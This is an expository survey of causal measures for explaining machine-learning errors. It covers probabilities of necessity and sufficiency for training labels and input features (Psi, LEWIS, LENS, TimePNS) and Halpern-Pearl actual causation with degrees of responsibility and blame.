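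The order can change when some labels are more trustworthy than others. Suppose an expert has checked the first neighbour, so that its label is reversed with probability 0.01 while the other two stay at 0.1. The first label's PS is still 0.95, because PS conditions on the label being different, however unlikely that is. The PS of each of the other two rises to 0.99. Enablement differs much more between the labels, at about 0.15 for the checked one and 0.92 for the others. The enablement values are arguably more useful for deciding which labels to inspect, so the slip may have improved the tool. Dividing by the number of surviving worlds in which label i differs gives PS from the same draws.

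### Replacing retraining with a weighted vote

Even with shared draws, very many training runs remain. Psi instead trains the real classifier once, stores some intermediate values, and uses them to predict how the classifier would respond to other labels.

Logistic regression gives an input x the score z = θ·x and turns it into a probability with h(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weights θ in steps. With labels coded as +1 and −1, each step adds α Σ yᵢ h(−yᵢzᵢ) xᵢ to θ, where α is the step size. The factor h(−yz) is the gradient weight of a training point. It is close to 0 for a point that the classifier already fits with a large margin yz, and close to 1 for a point it gets badly wrong. (The main text of the Psi paper prints h(yz), while the gradient in its appendix has h(−yz), which is the standard form.) Psi treats the weights from the next-to-last step as fixed and recomputes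 only the last step with the drawn labels Yᵢ. The score of the test case x becomes

θ·x = θ_prev·x + α Σ Yᵢ h(−yᵢzᵢ) (xᵢ·x)

The prediction is based on a weighted sum of the training labels. Each label's weight depends on how similar its example is to the test case and on the example's gradient weight, and the prediction is wrong when the sum has the wrong sign. Checking a new set of labels requires computing one sum instead of retraining the model.

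The formula is flawed because the gradient weight still contains the recorded label yᵢ after the drawn label Yᵢ has changed. Chakarov and colleagues justify the simplification by assuming that the scores of training points change little. But even if the score z stays the same, reversing y turns h(−yz) into h(yz). For example, a point fitted with margin 3 has weight 0.047, which should become 0.953 after a flip. The table shows the pull of a training point toward its recorded label before and after a flip.

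| Margin of the point | Pull before the flip | Pull after, standard gradient | Pull after, frozen weight | Change, standard | Change, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (well fitted) | 0.047 | −0.953 | −0.047 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −3 (badly fitted) | 0.953 | −0.047 | −0.953 | 1.00 | 1.91 |

Under the standard gradient, flipping a label changes the pull by exactly 1, regardless of the margin. With the frozen weight, flipping the badly fitted point has twenty times the effect of flipping the well-fitted one. Freezing the weight is unnecessary because the correct term, Y·h(−Yz), equals (Y + 1)/2 − h(z), which is already linear in the label. Psi's code may be more accurate than the printed formula, because the appendix mentions reusing stored scores across labels through the identity h(−z) = 1 − h(z), which the correct update needs.

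If the frozen weight is used, it shifts the ranking toward points that the classifier fits badly. That could help find isolated wrong labels, which the classifier tends to fit badly. In tests by Brophy and colleagues, checking examples in order of loss, highest first, found planted label errors about as well as the best influence methods did. But such success would owe little to the causal definition. With a systematic fault like Alice's, the weight could instead make wrong labels harder to find, because a classifier that has learned to call cars animals fits its mislabelled cars well, and the frozen weight then shrinks their votes.

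Recomputing only the last step is a separate approximation. The weights before that step were also fitted to the recorded labels, and retraining would change every step, so a single step usually captures only part of the change in the weights. Chakarov and colleagues note that one could recompute several steps instead. Yang and colleagues avoid both approximations by using the gradient for the changed label and adjusting for the curvature of the loss, as influence functions do. Even so, a substantial share of the flips they predicted did not occur after retraining.

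For boosted trees, Psi assumes that flipping a few labels changes neither the splits of any tree nor the scores passed on from earlier trees. The formula is then exact, because a flip changes the gradient by the same amount at any margin and does not change the denominator of the leaf's value. Each tree sorts inputs into leaves, and a label can affect the test case only through leaves that its example shares with the test case. Most labels therefore have a vote of exactly zero, whereas in logistic regression nearly every label has a small one.

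Brophy and colleagues provide indirect evidence on the first assumption. It is not literally true, since removing even one example often made small but significant changes to the trees. But methods that assume fixed splits were better at finding influential groups than methods that retrain fully after each removal. Across their smaller datasets, the method that kept the splits and refitted every leaf ranked first, both for removing examples and for editing labels. Full retraining seems to pick up chance details of how the trees split, which are a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. The evidence does not cover Psi's second assumption, because the top-ranked method lets a changed leaf affect later trees.

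### Worlds in which the mistake never happened

PS and enablement both describe worlds in which the prediction was right, but the developer wants to explain a prediction that was wrong. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, give PS a minor role for this reason. They want to explain events in which the cause and outcome both occurred. PS concerns cases in which neither occurred, so they think it addresses a different question.

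They add that a good explanation can have a tiny PS. Suppose an outcome normally occurs once in a trillion cases, but once in a hundred when the cause is present. The cause makes the outcome ten billion times more likely, yet its PS is only about 0.01. Their preferred measure, 1 − log P(Y(x) = y) / log P(y), is 5/6. PN is almost 1 if the cause is unconfounded and never prevents the outcome, because another sufficient cause of such a rare outcome is unlikely to have also been present.

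That calculation does not carry over to Psi, because the prior makes the mistake the usual outcome. With three neighbours, the mistake occurs in 972 of 1,000 worlds, so the argument from rarity shows only that PN is at least 1 − 0.972/0.99, or about 0.02. The other labels are usually enough to produce the mistake without the first, so it would be no coincidence if they were enough here.

The complaint about the choice of worlds does carry over, and Pearl grants part of it. A shot from 1,000 metres has a low PS for a death, because most such shots miss. If this one hit, the general tendency should not clear the person who fired it. He therefore defines a version of PS that takes evidence about the actual case into account. In his example, a rifleman who hits 99 per cent of the time fires at a prisoner, the prisoner dies, and the bullet turns up in the prisoner's leg, so that he must have died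 of fear. The shot's general PS is 0.99, but this particular shot should score zero. One cannot simply add the bullet to the conditions, since that would describe a living prisoner with a bullet already in his leg who is then shot again. Pearl conditions instead on what the evidence would be if the shot were fired:

P( Y(x) = y | E(x) = e, x′, y′ )

For training labels, this refinement removes the advantage of PS over the but-for test. The most obvious evidence about the actual case is the full list of other recorded labels, which changing label i does not affect. With those labels fixed, PS is 1 if changing label i alone would have removed the mistake, and undefined otherwise, because no world satisfies the conditions. PS therefore identifies the same labels as the but-for test and gives no score in the overdetermined cases for which Chakarov and colleagues adopted it. Their approach requires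 the other labels to remain uncertain, although the developer can read all of them in the file.

A better defence of Psi starts from the developer's aim, which is to correct the mistake. Every draw that survives line 4 is a set of label changes that repairs the prediction. PS is then the share of repairs involving label i that would fail if she left that change out. Enablement is the share of all repairs that need the change to label i. On this reading, these are the right worlds to consider, and the scores are a reasonable guide to which labels she should check first. But the scores describe possible repairs, and Haghighat and Janzing are right that this is different from describing what produced the mistake.

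### Causes that are not faults

A correct label can be sufficient for a mistake. Suppose the three neighbours are all correctly labelled positives, and the test case is an unusual negative that lies among them. Each label still has a PS of 0.95, because the calculation uses the prior and the recorded labels, not the true ones. A better feature or more examples of the unusual kind might fix the error. Changing two of the labels would also fix this prediction, but it would make those labels wrong.

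An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how far the two notions can diverge. They arbitrarily tagged 40 per cent of the applicants in a loan-default dataset X and the rest Y. They then relabelled 90 per cent of the creditworthy X applicants as defaulters, trained a logistic regression, and searched for the smallest set of labels behind each misclassification. On average, planted faults made up 60 per cent of the set for misclassified X applicants and 23 per cent for misclassified Y applicants. Some of the remaining labels may have been wrong in the original data, but Yang and colleagues suggest that the errors on Y applicants may have other sources, such as a model too simple for the task.

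They also propose contesting automated decisions by finding a small set of training labels whose reversal changes the prediction. In a hate-speech dataset with 1,000 deliberately reversed labels, the classifier flagged "We will never forget their heroism" as hateful. Correcting the label of one training text, "TRUTH NO LIE", reversed that prediction. A user facing a ban would have good grounds for appeal because the training label was wrong, which a reader can see from the text. The small size of the set adds little support, because relabelling less than 2 per cent of the training data reverses the prediction for many test cases, including some that the model predicts with high confidence.

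Chakarov and colleagues partly allow for this. Psi returns the highest-scoring examples, and the user is supposed to examine them, fix any label that looks wrong, and retrain. However, they also flip high-scoring labels without inspection and report that the classifier improves on unseen data. This result is useful when many labels are wrong, as they were in those tests, but it doesn't justify flipping labels in a clean dataset.

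One could try to make the program estimate faults directly by assuming that the prior expresses how likely each label is to be wrong, and that the developer is sure a classifier trained on the true labels would get the test case right. The surviving worlds are then the candidates for the truth, and the share of them in which label i differs is the probability that the label is wrong. With three neighbours this is 19 out of 28, or 0.68, up from 0.1 before anyone saw the mistake. Enablement, at 0.64, is the probability that the label is wrong and that the right prediction depends on correcting it. Both interpretations require the developer to be right about the classifier. For the unusual negative among true positives the developer would be wrong, because the true labels do produce the mistake, and line 4 discards the real world along with the other worlds that produce it.

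Using more test cases with known answers gives some protection against relabellings that correct one odd case but make other predictions wrong. In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) start with a small set of items whose labels someone has verified. They search for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that makes the retrained model predict all these trusted items correctly, and pass the changed labels to human experts as possible bugs. A relabelling that makes the prediction for any trusted item wrong is therefore rejected. Psi lacks this safeguard because it considers only misclassified test cases. A set of labels that corrected the prediction for Alice's car but made the model classify every elephant as a vehicle would count as a world without the mistake. Chakarov and colleagues leave the use of correctly classified cases to future work.

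## Responsibility of an input feature as a probability of necessity or sufficiency

An applicant wrongly refused by a trained lending model wants to know which entry on her application led to the refusal, and correcting training labels does not help her find out. Here the candidate cause is a feature of the misclassified case, the trained model stays fixed, and the alternative worlds differ in their inputs. Researchers have adapted the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to this setting in several ways, which differ mainly in where the alternative inputs come from.

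### Two loan decisions

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, introduced LEWIS, a system that explains a model from records of its inputs and outputs. Let o be a favourable decision and o′ an unfavourable one, let x be a better value of some feature and x′ a worse one, and let O(x) be the decision after an intervention that sets the feature to x. Among cases that share the attributes k, LEWIS computes three scores:

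- Necessity score: NEC = P( O(x′) = o′ | x, o, k )
- Sufficiency score: SUF = P( O(x) = o | x′, o′, k )
- Necessity and sufficiency score: NESUF = P( O(x) = o and O(x′) = o′ | k )

These scores are Pearl's probability of necessity (PN), probability of sufficiency (PS), and probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), calculated within a group. The group can be everyone, a subpopulation such as men under 30, or people who match one applicant.

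In the running example, a lending model rejects an applicant called Maeve. Her loan purpose has a sufficiency score of 28 per cent, which is the probability that the model would have approved the loan if the purpose had been furniture. The model approves another applicant, Irrfan, whose credit history has a necessity score of 53 per cent, which is the probability that the model would have rejected him if his history had been worse.

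The scores' names refer to the better value and the favourable decision, which is confusing when explaining a rejection. For Maeve, the candidate cause is her actual loan purpose, x′, and the outcome is the rejection, o′. The PS of one value for an outcome equals the PN of the opposite value for the opposite outcome, so the 28 per cent is also the probability that Maeve's actual purpose was necessary for her rejection, compared with furniture. If both decisions were mistakes, LEWIS would compute the probability that the mistake depended on the feature for both Maeve and Irrfan, but under two different names.

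Pearl's probability of sufficiency (PS) of Maeve's loan purpose for her rejection is the share of similar applicants approved for furniture loans whom the model would have rejected if they had stated her purpose.

Anyone with access to the model could change the purpose on Maeve's form, run the model again and get a yes or no. LEWIS gives a probability because it estimates, from past decisions, how often the change would have helped rejected applicants like her. It also reports the highest score among the alternative values, so by its estimate no other purpose would have helped her more than furniture.

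### What the causal diagram adds

Suppose a lending model approves an application if and only if the applicant's income is high. Half the applicants have a degree. Income is high for 70 per cent of those with a degree and 30 per cent of those without, so these are also the approval rates. Would the model have approved a rejected applicant without a degree if she had had one?

The records cannot settle this. Degrees may raise incomes, or wealthy families may both send their children to university and find them well-paid jobs. LEWIS therefore takes a causal diagram as input, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The diagram shows which confounders the analyst has to hold constant when comparing people. Let c stand for their values. If the better value never turns an approval into a rejection (monotonicity), then

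SUF = [ Σ_c P(o | c, x, k) · P(c | x′, k) − P(o | x′, k) ] / P(o′ | x′, k)

The sum is the approval rate that people with the worse value would have had with the better one. If degrees raise incomes and there is no confounder c to adjust for, the sum is 0.7 and the score is (0.7 − 0.3)/0.7, or 0.57. Suppose instead that family wealth alone determines income, and that 70 per cent of graduates and 30 per cent of the others come from wealthy families. The sum is then 0.3 and the score is zero, even though the model and its records of degrees, incomes and decisions are the same as before.

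Few lenders have such a diagram. Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, point out that LEWIS assumes no confounding when it isn't given a diagram. It would then return 0.57 in both cases. They instead estimate the diagram from the data, with constraints such as requiring that the model's prediction cause none of the features. In their simulations, some combinations of constraint and estimation method gave more accurate scores than using no diagram. But the methods for estimating diagrams make their own assumptions, such as linear effects or noise that is not normally distributed.

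The formula for SUF does not require the structural equations, but it does require monotonicity. Without monotonicity, LEWIS can only bound the score. For a feature with two values, the bounds are those of Tian and Pearl, computed within the group. With more values, the upper bound keeps the same form, but the lower bound becomes

max{ 0, [ P(o′, x | k) + P(o′, x′ | k) − P(O(x) = o′ | k) ] / P(o′, x′ | k) }

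This is weaker, because people with any third value drop out of the numerator.

In the version of the example where degrees raise incomes, the score lies between 0.57 and 1. It could reach 1 only if a degree also lowered the incomes of everyone who would have earned well without it.

### Searching for a change that is enough

Applicants may care less about scores than about what to do next. For them, LEWIS searches for the cheapest change that is likely to reverse the decision. The user lists the features that an applicant can alter, such as savings or loan duration, and sets a cost for each change and a threshold α. LEWIS then minimises the total cost, subject to a sufficiency score of at least α. If a is the current set of values and â the new one, the formula for SUF turns this condition into

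P(o | â, k) ≥ P(o | a, k) + α · P(o′ | a, k)

The right-hand side is a constant, and Galhotra and colleagues model the log-odds of approval as a linear function of the features. The condition therefore becomes a linear constraint, and a standard integer-programming solver can find the best combination. In the degree example, α = 0.5 requires an approval rate of at least 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, which graduates exceed. With α = 0.9, the required rate is 0.93, and a degree is no longer enough.

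Watson and colleagues treat this kind of search as a special case of a more general one. Their framework has four parts: the model, a probability distribution over inputs (the context), a set of conditions that inputs may satisfy (the factors), and an order of preference among the factors. A factor can be a single value, a combination of values, or a record that someone intervened on a variable. The preference order might put cheap changes before expensive ones, or short lists of features before long ones. Their algorithm, LENS, works as follows:

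1. Draw a sample of inputs from the context and run the model on them.
2. Go through the factors, starting with the most preferable.
3. Skip a factor if a preferable one has already passed.
4. Otherwise, compute the share of inputs satisfying the factor that receive the outcome, and keep the factor if this share reaches a threshold τ.
5. Report how much of the outcome the factors kept, and the less preferable ones they stand for, cover between them.

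Watson and colleagues call the share in step 4 the probability of sufficiency and the coverage in step 5 the probability of necessity. Raising τ makes each listed factor more reliable but leaves more of the outcome unexplained.

In one of Watson and colleagues' examples, a network trained on film reviews misclassified "read book forget movie" as positive. They replaced words with "plate" in every combination and ran the network each time. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough for a positive prediction, and replacing any one of the three made the prediction negative. Each of these words was therefore a but-for cause of the error, unlike the labels of the three neighbours, none of which mattered alone. The result depends on the replacement word. The researchers avoided the standard placeholder for unknown words because the network classifies it as positive.

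LENS examines every combination of features, which is impractical for long texts or images. For spam emails, Watson and colleagues reduced each message to ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line. LENS can then attribute a result to the subject line but not to a particular word in it.

### Changing one feature and leaving the others alone

A simpler approach, used in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), assumes that any feature can change without affecting the others. The paper leaves causal links between features to future work. In the version of its definitions that uses the but-for test, a feature value's necessity for a prediction is the share of cases with both that value and that prediction whose prediction would change if only that feature changed. The value's sufficiency is the share of all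 cases that would receive that prediction if the feature were set to that value.

One of their examples is a model that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, where each feature is 0 or 1. If all eight inputs are equally likely, x₁ = 1 has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.75 for the output 1, while x₂ = 1 scores 0.5 on both. Pearl's PS for x₂ = 1 is only 1/3 because it excludes the case where the output is already 1 with x₂ = 0.

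Realistic models have too many cases to count, so Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues use existing programs that search for counterfactual explanations. To measure necessity, they let the program change only the feature in question and record how often it finds an input with a different prediction. To measure sufficiency, they run the search once with all features free and once with this feature fixed, and take the drop in the share of counterfactuals found. The feature is close to sufficient if fixing it makes the prediction much harder to change. These scores also depend on the search program, because a counterfactual that it fails to find counts as nonexistent.

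They used the scores to check two popular methods of ranking features: LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values from game theory. The top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the three benchmark datasets, the search found more counterfactuals by changing everything except the top three features than by changing any of those three. On hospital records with over 200 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature reversed the prediction more often than changing its first-ranked feature.

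In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) drop the search program because it works poorly with many features. They study models that predict whether a drilling site holds oil or gas. To measure necessity, they vary one feature of a site over a range of values and count how often the prediction changes. To measure sufficiency, they copy the feature's value from a site with the target prediction into sites with the opposite prediction, and count how many of those predictions switch. This score is much closer to Pearl's PS than Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues' sufficiency score is, because it starts from cases without the outcome.

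### Filling in the other features from the data

Changing features independently can produce inputs that never occur, such as a retired applicant aged 20, and a model's response to these may be irrelevant. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) avoid such inputs by conditioning on features instead of intervening on them. They keep the values of some features and fill in the rest according to how often each combination occurs with the values kept. The same-decision probability is the chance that the model then makes the same decision as on the full input.

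This probability is hard to compute exactly, even for very simple models. They therefore maximise the expected prediction, which is the model's average output over the filled-in inputs, while limiting the number of features kept. This also guarantees a minimum same-decision probability. If the model decides positively when its output is at least T, and the output can never exceed U with the kept features fixed, then

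same-decision probability ≥ (expected prediction − T) / (U − T)

The bound holds because the average is taken over predictions that are at most U for inputs with the same decision and at most T for the others. With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an expected prediction of 0.9, at least 80 per cent of the filled-in inputs receive the same decision.

Conditioning makes the filled-in inputs realistic, but the resulting score can no longer be interpreted causally. In the degree example, an applicant known only to have no degree has a 70 per cent chance of rejection, whether degrees raise incomes or merely correlate with family wealth. The model does not use the education field in either case, so the figure reflects only that having no degree is evidence of low income.

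### Regions and stretches of a signal

Two methods from 2026 apply the same ideas to units larger than single features, again for a fixed predictor. Chen and colleagues look for a region A of the input space and a region B of the outputs, such that inputs in A lead to outputs in B and inputs outside A do not. They draw one input at random from the data inside A and, independently, another from the data outside it. They take the PS to be the probability that the first input's output is in B, the PN to be the probability that the second input's output is not in B, and the PNS to be the product of the two.

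The independent draws change the meaning of PNS. Pearl's version compares one case under two conditions, whereas here the two inputs are different cases. For the blurred photographs, multiplying the two rates gave 0.27, while testing each photograph with and without blur gave 0.24. A perfect score is possible in principle, since A could be the exact set of inputs that the model maps to B, but for a neural network this set is usually too irregular to describe. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict A to regions with a quadratic boundary, such as ellipsoids, and to a subset of the features. A high PNS thus means that a simple shape summarises the model's behaviour well, but it does not show why a particular case went wrong.

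Chen and colleagues report that their method achieved PNS values on unseen data of 0.99 for classifying mushrooms, 0.98 for predicting missed debt payments, 0.95 for phishing websites and 0.75 for German credit. On the same tasks, LEWIS scored between 0.35 and 0.68, and LENS between 0.25 and 0.51. LEWIS and LENS select features but do not produce regions, so Chen and colleagues built boxes around the average values of the selected features. The low scores may therefore reflect the boxes as much as the choice of features.

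*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents TimePNS, a method for explaining classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings. TimePNS uses a mask to select parts of a signal. One intervention keeps the selected parts and replaces the rest with random values typical of the training data, and the complementary intervention replaces the selected parts and keeps the rest. The PS of a mask is the probability that keeping only the selected parts preserves the prediction, given that replacing them changes it. The PN is the probability that replacing the selected parts changes the prediction, given that keeping only them preserves it. Pearl conditions on what actually happened, but both conditions here are hypothetical, because nothing in the actual signal is replaced.

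TimePNS first learns a mask that preserves the prediction, together with a model of hidden factors that generate the signal and influence one another over time. Next, it changes one hidden factor, passes the change on to the factors it affects, reconstructs the signal and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. It then retrains the mask to favour the parts that matter most by this measure. On three synthetic datasets with known relevant regions, TimePNS had the best area under the precision-recall curve. On one of them it scored 0.75, against 0.69 for the next best method. Its recall there was among the lower scores, so its selection was mostly relevant but incomplete.

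A recording from an epilepsy dataset shows why necessity must be tested separately from sufficiency. Three methods each selected half of the time steps, and each half was enough to preserve the prediction. Removing the half chosen by an older method, TimeX, lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, while removing the half chosen by TimePNS lowered it by 0.740. The signal evidently contained more than one sufficient part, as with the marksmen in the firing squad. PS may be formally undefined for TimeX's mask, because its definition conditions on the prediction changing when the mask is removed, which hardly ever happens.

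### Changing the applicant or changing the form

These methods differ mainly in whether a change to one feature should also change the features it causes in the world. The table illustrates the difference for the lending model that uses only income. It gives the chance of rejection when only "no degree" is fixed for an applicant.

| How the method treats "no degree" | If degrees raise incomes | If family wealth explains both |
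|---|---|---|
| Writes it on the form and draws income from all applicants | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Intervenes on education in the world | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Conditions on it | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The overall rejection rate is 0.50, so the first row correctly shows that the model ignores education. The second row shows how not having a degree affects an applicant's chances, and the third shows what a lender can predict from an applicant not having one.

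Watson and colleagues allow either kind of change and compare the two for a 23-year-old man whom a credit model rejected. When features changed independently, the options for reversing the decision included having a highly skilled job and taking a loan of 30 months instead of 45. When changes spread through a causal model of the applicant, the options included being 24, a very small change, and being female. Letting changes spread gives more importance to variables that influence many others. The example used a sufficiency threshold of zero, so the listed changes may not be reliable ways to get the loan.

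The case for modelling changes in the world, rather than only in the model's inputs, is strongest for people affected by a decision, because an applicant cannot raise her income while everything that depends on it stays the same. Auditors also need to detect indirect discrimination. Galhotra and colleagues cite an online shop that set prices by customers' distance from competitors' stores, and so charged poorer people more without using income. A score limited to the model's inputs would give income no responsibility for the prices. Galhotra and colleagues also call explanations based on correlation "incorrect and misleading". Watson and colleagues reject this claim as inconsistent with many ordinary uses of necessity and sufficiency.

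For a developer who has to repair the model, changing only the input is usually the better choice. It requires no causal diagram, and the developer can check the answer by running the model. A developer who saw a score of 0.57 for education could end up looking for a fault in how the model handles a field it never reads.

Errors raise a further difficulty for world-changing scores, because an error depends on the actual outcome as well as the decision. Suppose the model approves a borrower who then defaults. Editing the savings field leaves the default unchanged, so the error disappears only if the decision changes. But if the borrower had really had more savings, the model might still have approved the loan and the borrower might have repaid it, which would have removed the error without changing the decision. LEWIS's scores cover only the decision, so explaining the error in this sense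 would also require a causal model of repayment.

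## Responsibility in the single case: actual causation

PN and PS can give a feature a high score even if the system never used it in the case at hand. Theorists of actual causation take everything that happened in the case as known, including the steps between input and output, and look for the events that produced the outcome.

The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination, as with the two marksmen, and preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and blocks another that would have produced it. In the standard example of preemption, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause. Most people think that her throw was a cause and Billy's was not.

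Preemption is the harder problem. The bottle shatters if either child throws, so the two throws have the same relation to the outcome, but a good definition of actual causation has to treat them differently.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. All three versions apply to a given structural causal model with given background factors, and all have three clauses. X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome if:

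1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome depends on X, in a sense that differs between the versions.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it would do. Without this clause, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

In the original version, the second clause has two parts. The first lets the analyst change other variables before applying the but-for test. Suppose Billy had not thrown. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and stays intact if she doesn't, so her throw passes the test. Billy's throw also passes if we suppose that Suzy had not thrown, but the second part rules it out. This part requires that, with the candidate cause at its actual value and the supposed changes in place, the outcome still occurs even if the analyst returns any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

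Applying this requires variables for what happened between the throws and the shattering. One records whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and another records whether Billy's does, which happens only if he throws and hers does not hit. If Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and "Billy's rock hits" is reset to its actual value, no, then the bottle survives. Billy's throw therefore fails the second part, while Suzy's passes it.

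The 2005 version makes the second part stricter by requiring that the outcome also occur when the analyst makes only some of the supposed changes. This dealt with one counterexample, but critics soon found others.

Halpern's 2015 version drops the second part and restricts the first. The analyst may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, and the variables held fixed are called witnesses. There must be a set of witnesses W with actual values w, and an alternative value x′, such that the outcome does not occur when X = x′ and W = w. For Suzy, the witness is that Billy's rock did not hit. If that is held fixed and she does not throw, the bottle survives. No choice of witnesses gives this result for Billy, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether he throws or not.

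Every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions. The latest is the strictest, since anything that is part of a cause under it is a cause under the other two. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, so he settles for showing that his is useful.

The verdicts also depend on the causal model. If the analyst leaves out the two variables for hitting, Suzy's and Billy's throws become interchangeable, and the 2015 version counts the two throws together as the cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this dependence an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the situation better. Anyone explaining a machine-learning error also has to choose a causal model, and the usual one leaves out everything between input and output.

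### When the inputs are the only variables

Researchers often treat a trained model's inputs as variables that do not affect one another, and its output as the only other variable. Holding an input at its actual value then makes no difference, because changing the other inputs would not have changed it, and holding the output at its actual value only prevents it from changing. Witnesses are therefore unnecessary, and under the 2015 definition an actual cause is a minimal set of inputs whose change flips the output.

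The same reasoning applies to training labels and the prediction they lead to. In the three-neighbour example, where three positive labels produce a wrong prediction, each pair of labels is an actual cause of the error, and each label is part of two such causes. In these terms, the smallest set of labels that Yang and colleagues search for is a smallest actual cause of the prediction.

This simpler model cannot represent preemption, because it has no intermediate steps where one cause could block another. Actual causation reduces to the but-for test applied to groups of inputs, so any two systems that compute the same output from the same inputs get the same causes, even if they work differently inside.

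### Degree of responsibility

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, changing any one supporter's vote would change the result, but no single vote would change an 11–0 result. Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, every supporter is a cause of the victory in both elections. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* introduced a score that distinguishes the two cases. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause being scored. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. Each supporter gets 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election, where five others must switch before any one vote is decisive. In the three-neighbour example, one other label must change first, so each label gets 1/2.

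Holding a variable at its actual value does not count as a change, so Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the model includes whether Billy's rock hit, and 1/2 if it does not. Chockler and Halpern point out that the degree of 1 relies on an impossible world, in which Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and his perfectly accurate throw misses. If the analyst rules out such worlds, the only way to make Suzy's throw decisive is to remove Billy's, and her degree falls to 1/2.

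For a training label in a vote, a degree of 1/10 means that the smallest repair in which the label matters changes ten labels. Unlike PS, the degree requires no assumption about how often labels are wrong, but it ignores how many repairs there are. If changing any ten of 200 similar labels removes a mistake, each label gets 1/10. Each would also get 1/10 if there were only ten labels and all of them had to change.

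Database researchers have used the degree of responsibility to explain why a query returned a particular answer, which can help to trace errors to specific records. Suppose a delivery firm's database wrongly reports that goods can travel from one depot to another. One record lists a direct route, and two others list the halves of a route with one stop. Each of the three records has a degree of 1/2, because deleting one suitable other record makes the answer depend on it. But the direct record is enough to produce the answer by itself, and the other two produce it only together. If each record were independently present with probability one half, adding or removing the direct record would change the answer three quarters of the time, compared with one quarter for each of the others. Urbaniak and colleagues note that in 2016 Babak Salimi, who later helped develop LEWIS, and others found the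 degree's rankings of database records unintuitive and replaced the degree with a score based on causal effects.

Experiments on people's judgements are more favourable. Urbaniak and colleagues cite 2010 work by the psychologists Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado, in which participants divided responsibility for a group's result among its members, under different rules for combining individual contributions. Chockler and Halpern's account predicted the participants' answers better than competing psychological models. This supports the degree as a description of how people divide responsibility within a team, but it is weak evidence about how to score an income field or a training label, and no evidence about which label to correct. The basic degree also does not account for how normal an event was, which Halpern notes affects people's causal judgements.

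### Blame under uncertainty

Computing the degree of responsibility requires knowing what happened and how the system works. For people who act without this knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

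The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs one uses. Relative to their own beliefs, a doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous for patients with high blood pressure has no blame for a death. A lawyer could argue that the court should use what the doctor ought to have known, and the blame might then be high.

An annotator labelling the first of the three neighbours is in a similar position. Suppose she marks it positive and believes that each of the other two will independently be positive with probability 0.9. Both others are positive with probability 0.81, in which case her label has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Exactly one is positive with probability 0.18, and her label is then decisive, with a degree of 1. Otherwise the prediction is right and her label's degree is 0. Her blame for the error is 0.81 × 1/2 + 0.18 = 0.585. PNS is 0.18 here because it gives no weight to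 worlds in which all three labels are positive.

### The cost of searching for causes

Under the original definition, deciding whether an event is a cause is NP-complete when every variable has two values, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the model. The problem is harder when variables can take more values. Computing the degree of responsibility takes little more work, because we can find k by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

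Halpern's 2015 version has lower complexity, but a brute-force search through witnesses is still impractical for large models. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers approximate algorithms whose precision the user can adjust. If the inputs are the only variables, the analyst doesn't have to search for witnesses but still has to search through groups of inputs.

### Sufficient and necessary pixels

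Image classifiers have too many inputs for an exhaustive search, but approximate methods can handle them. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) represents each pixel as a variable with two values, visible and masked, and these variables do not affect one another. The output variable records whether the classifier still assigns the image to its original class. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that produces the original class when everything else is masked. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose masking removes the original class. A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary.

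A necessary explanation is therefore an actual cause of the classification, with masking as the only change allowed. A sufficient explanation is an actual cause in the fully masked image, where it is a minimal set of pixels whose unmasking restores the original class. The relation between necessary and sufficient explanations resembles the duality between PN and PS.

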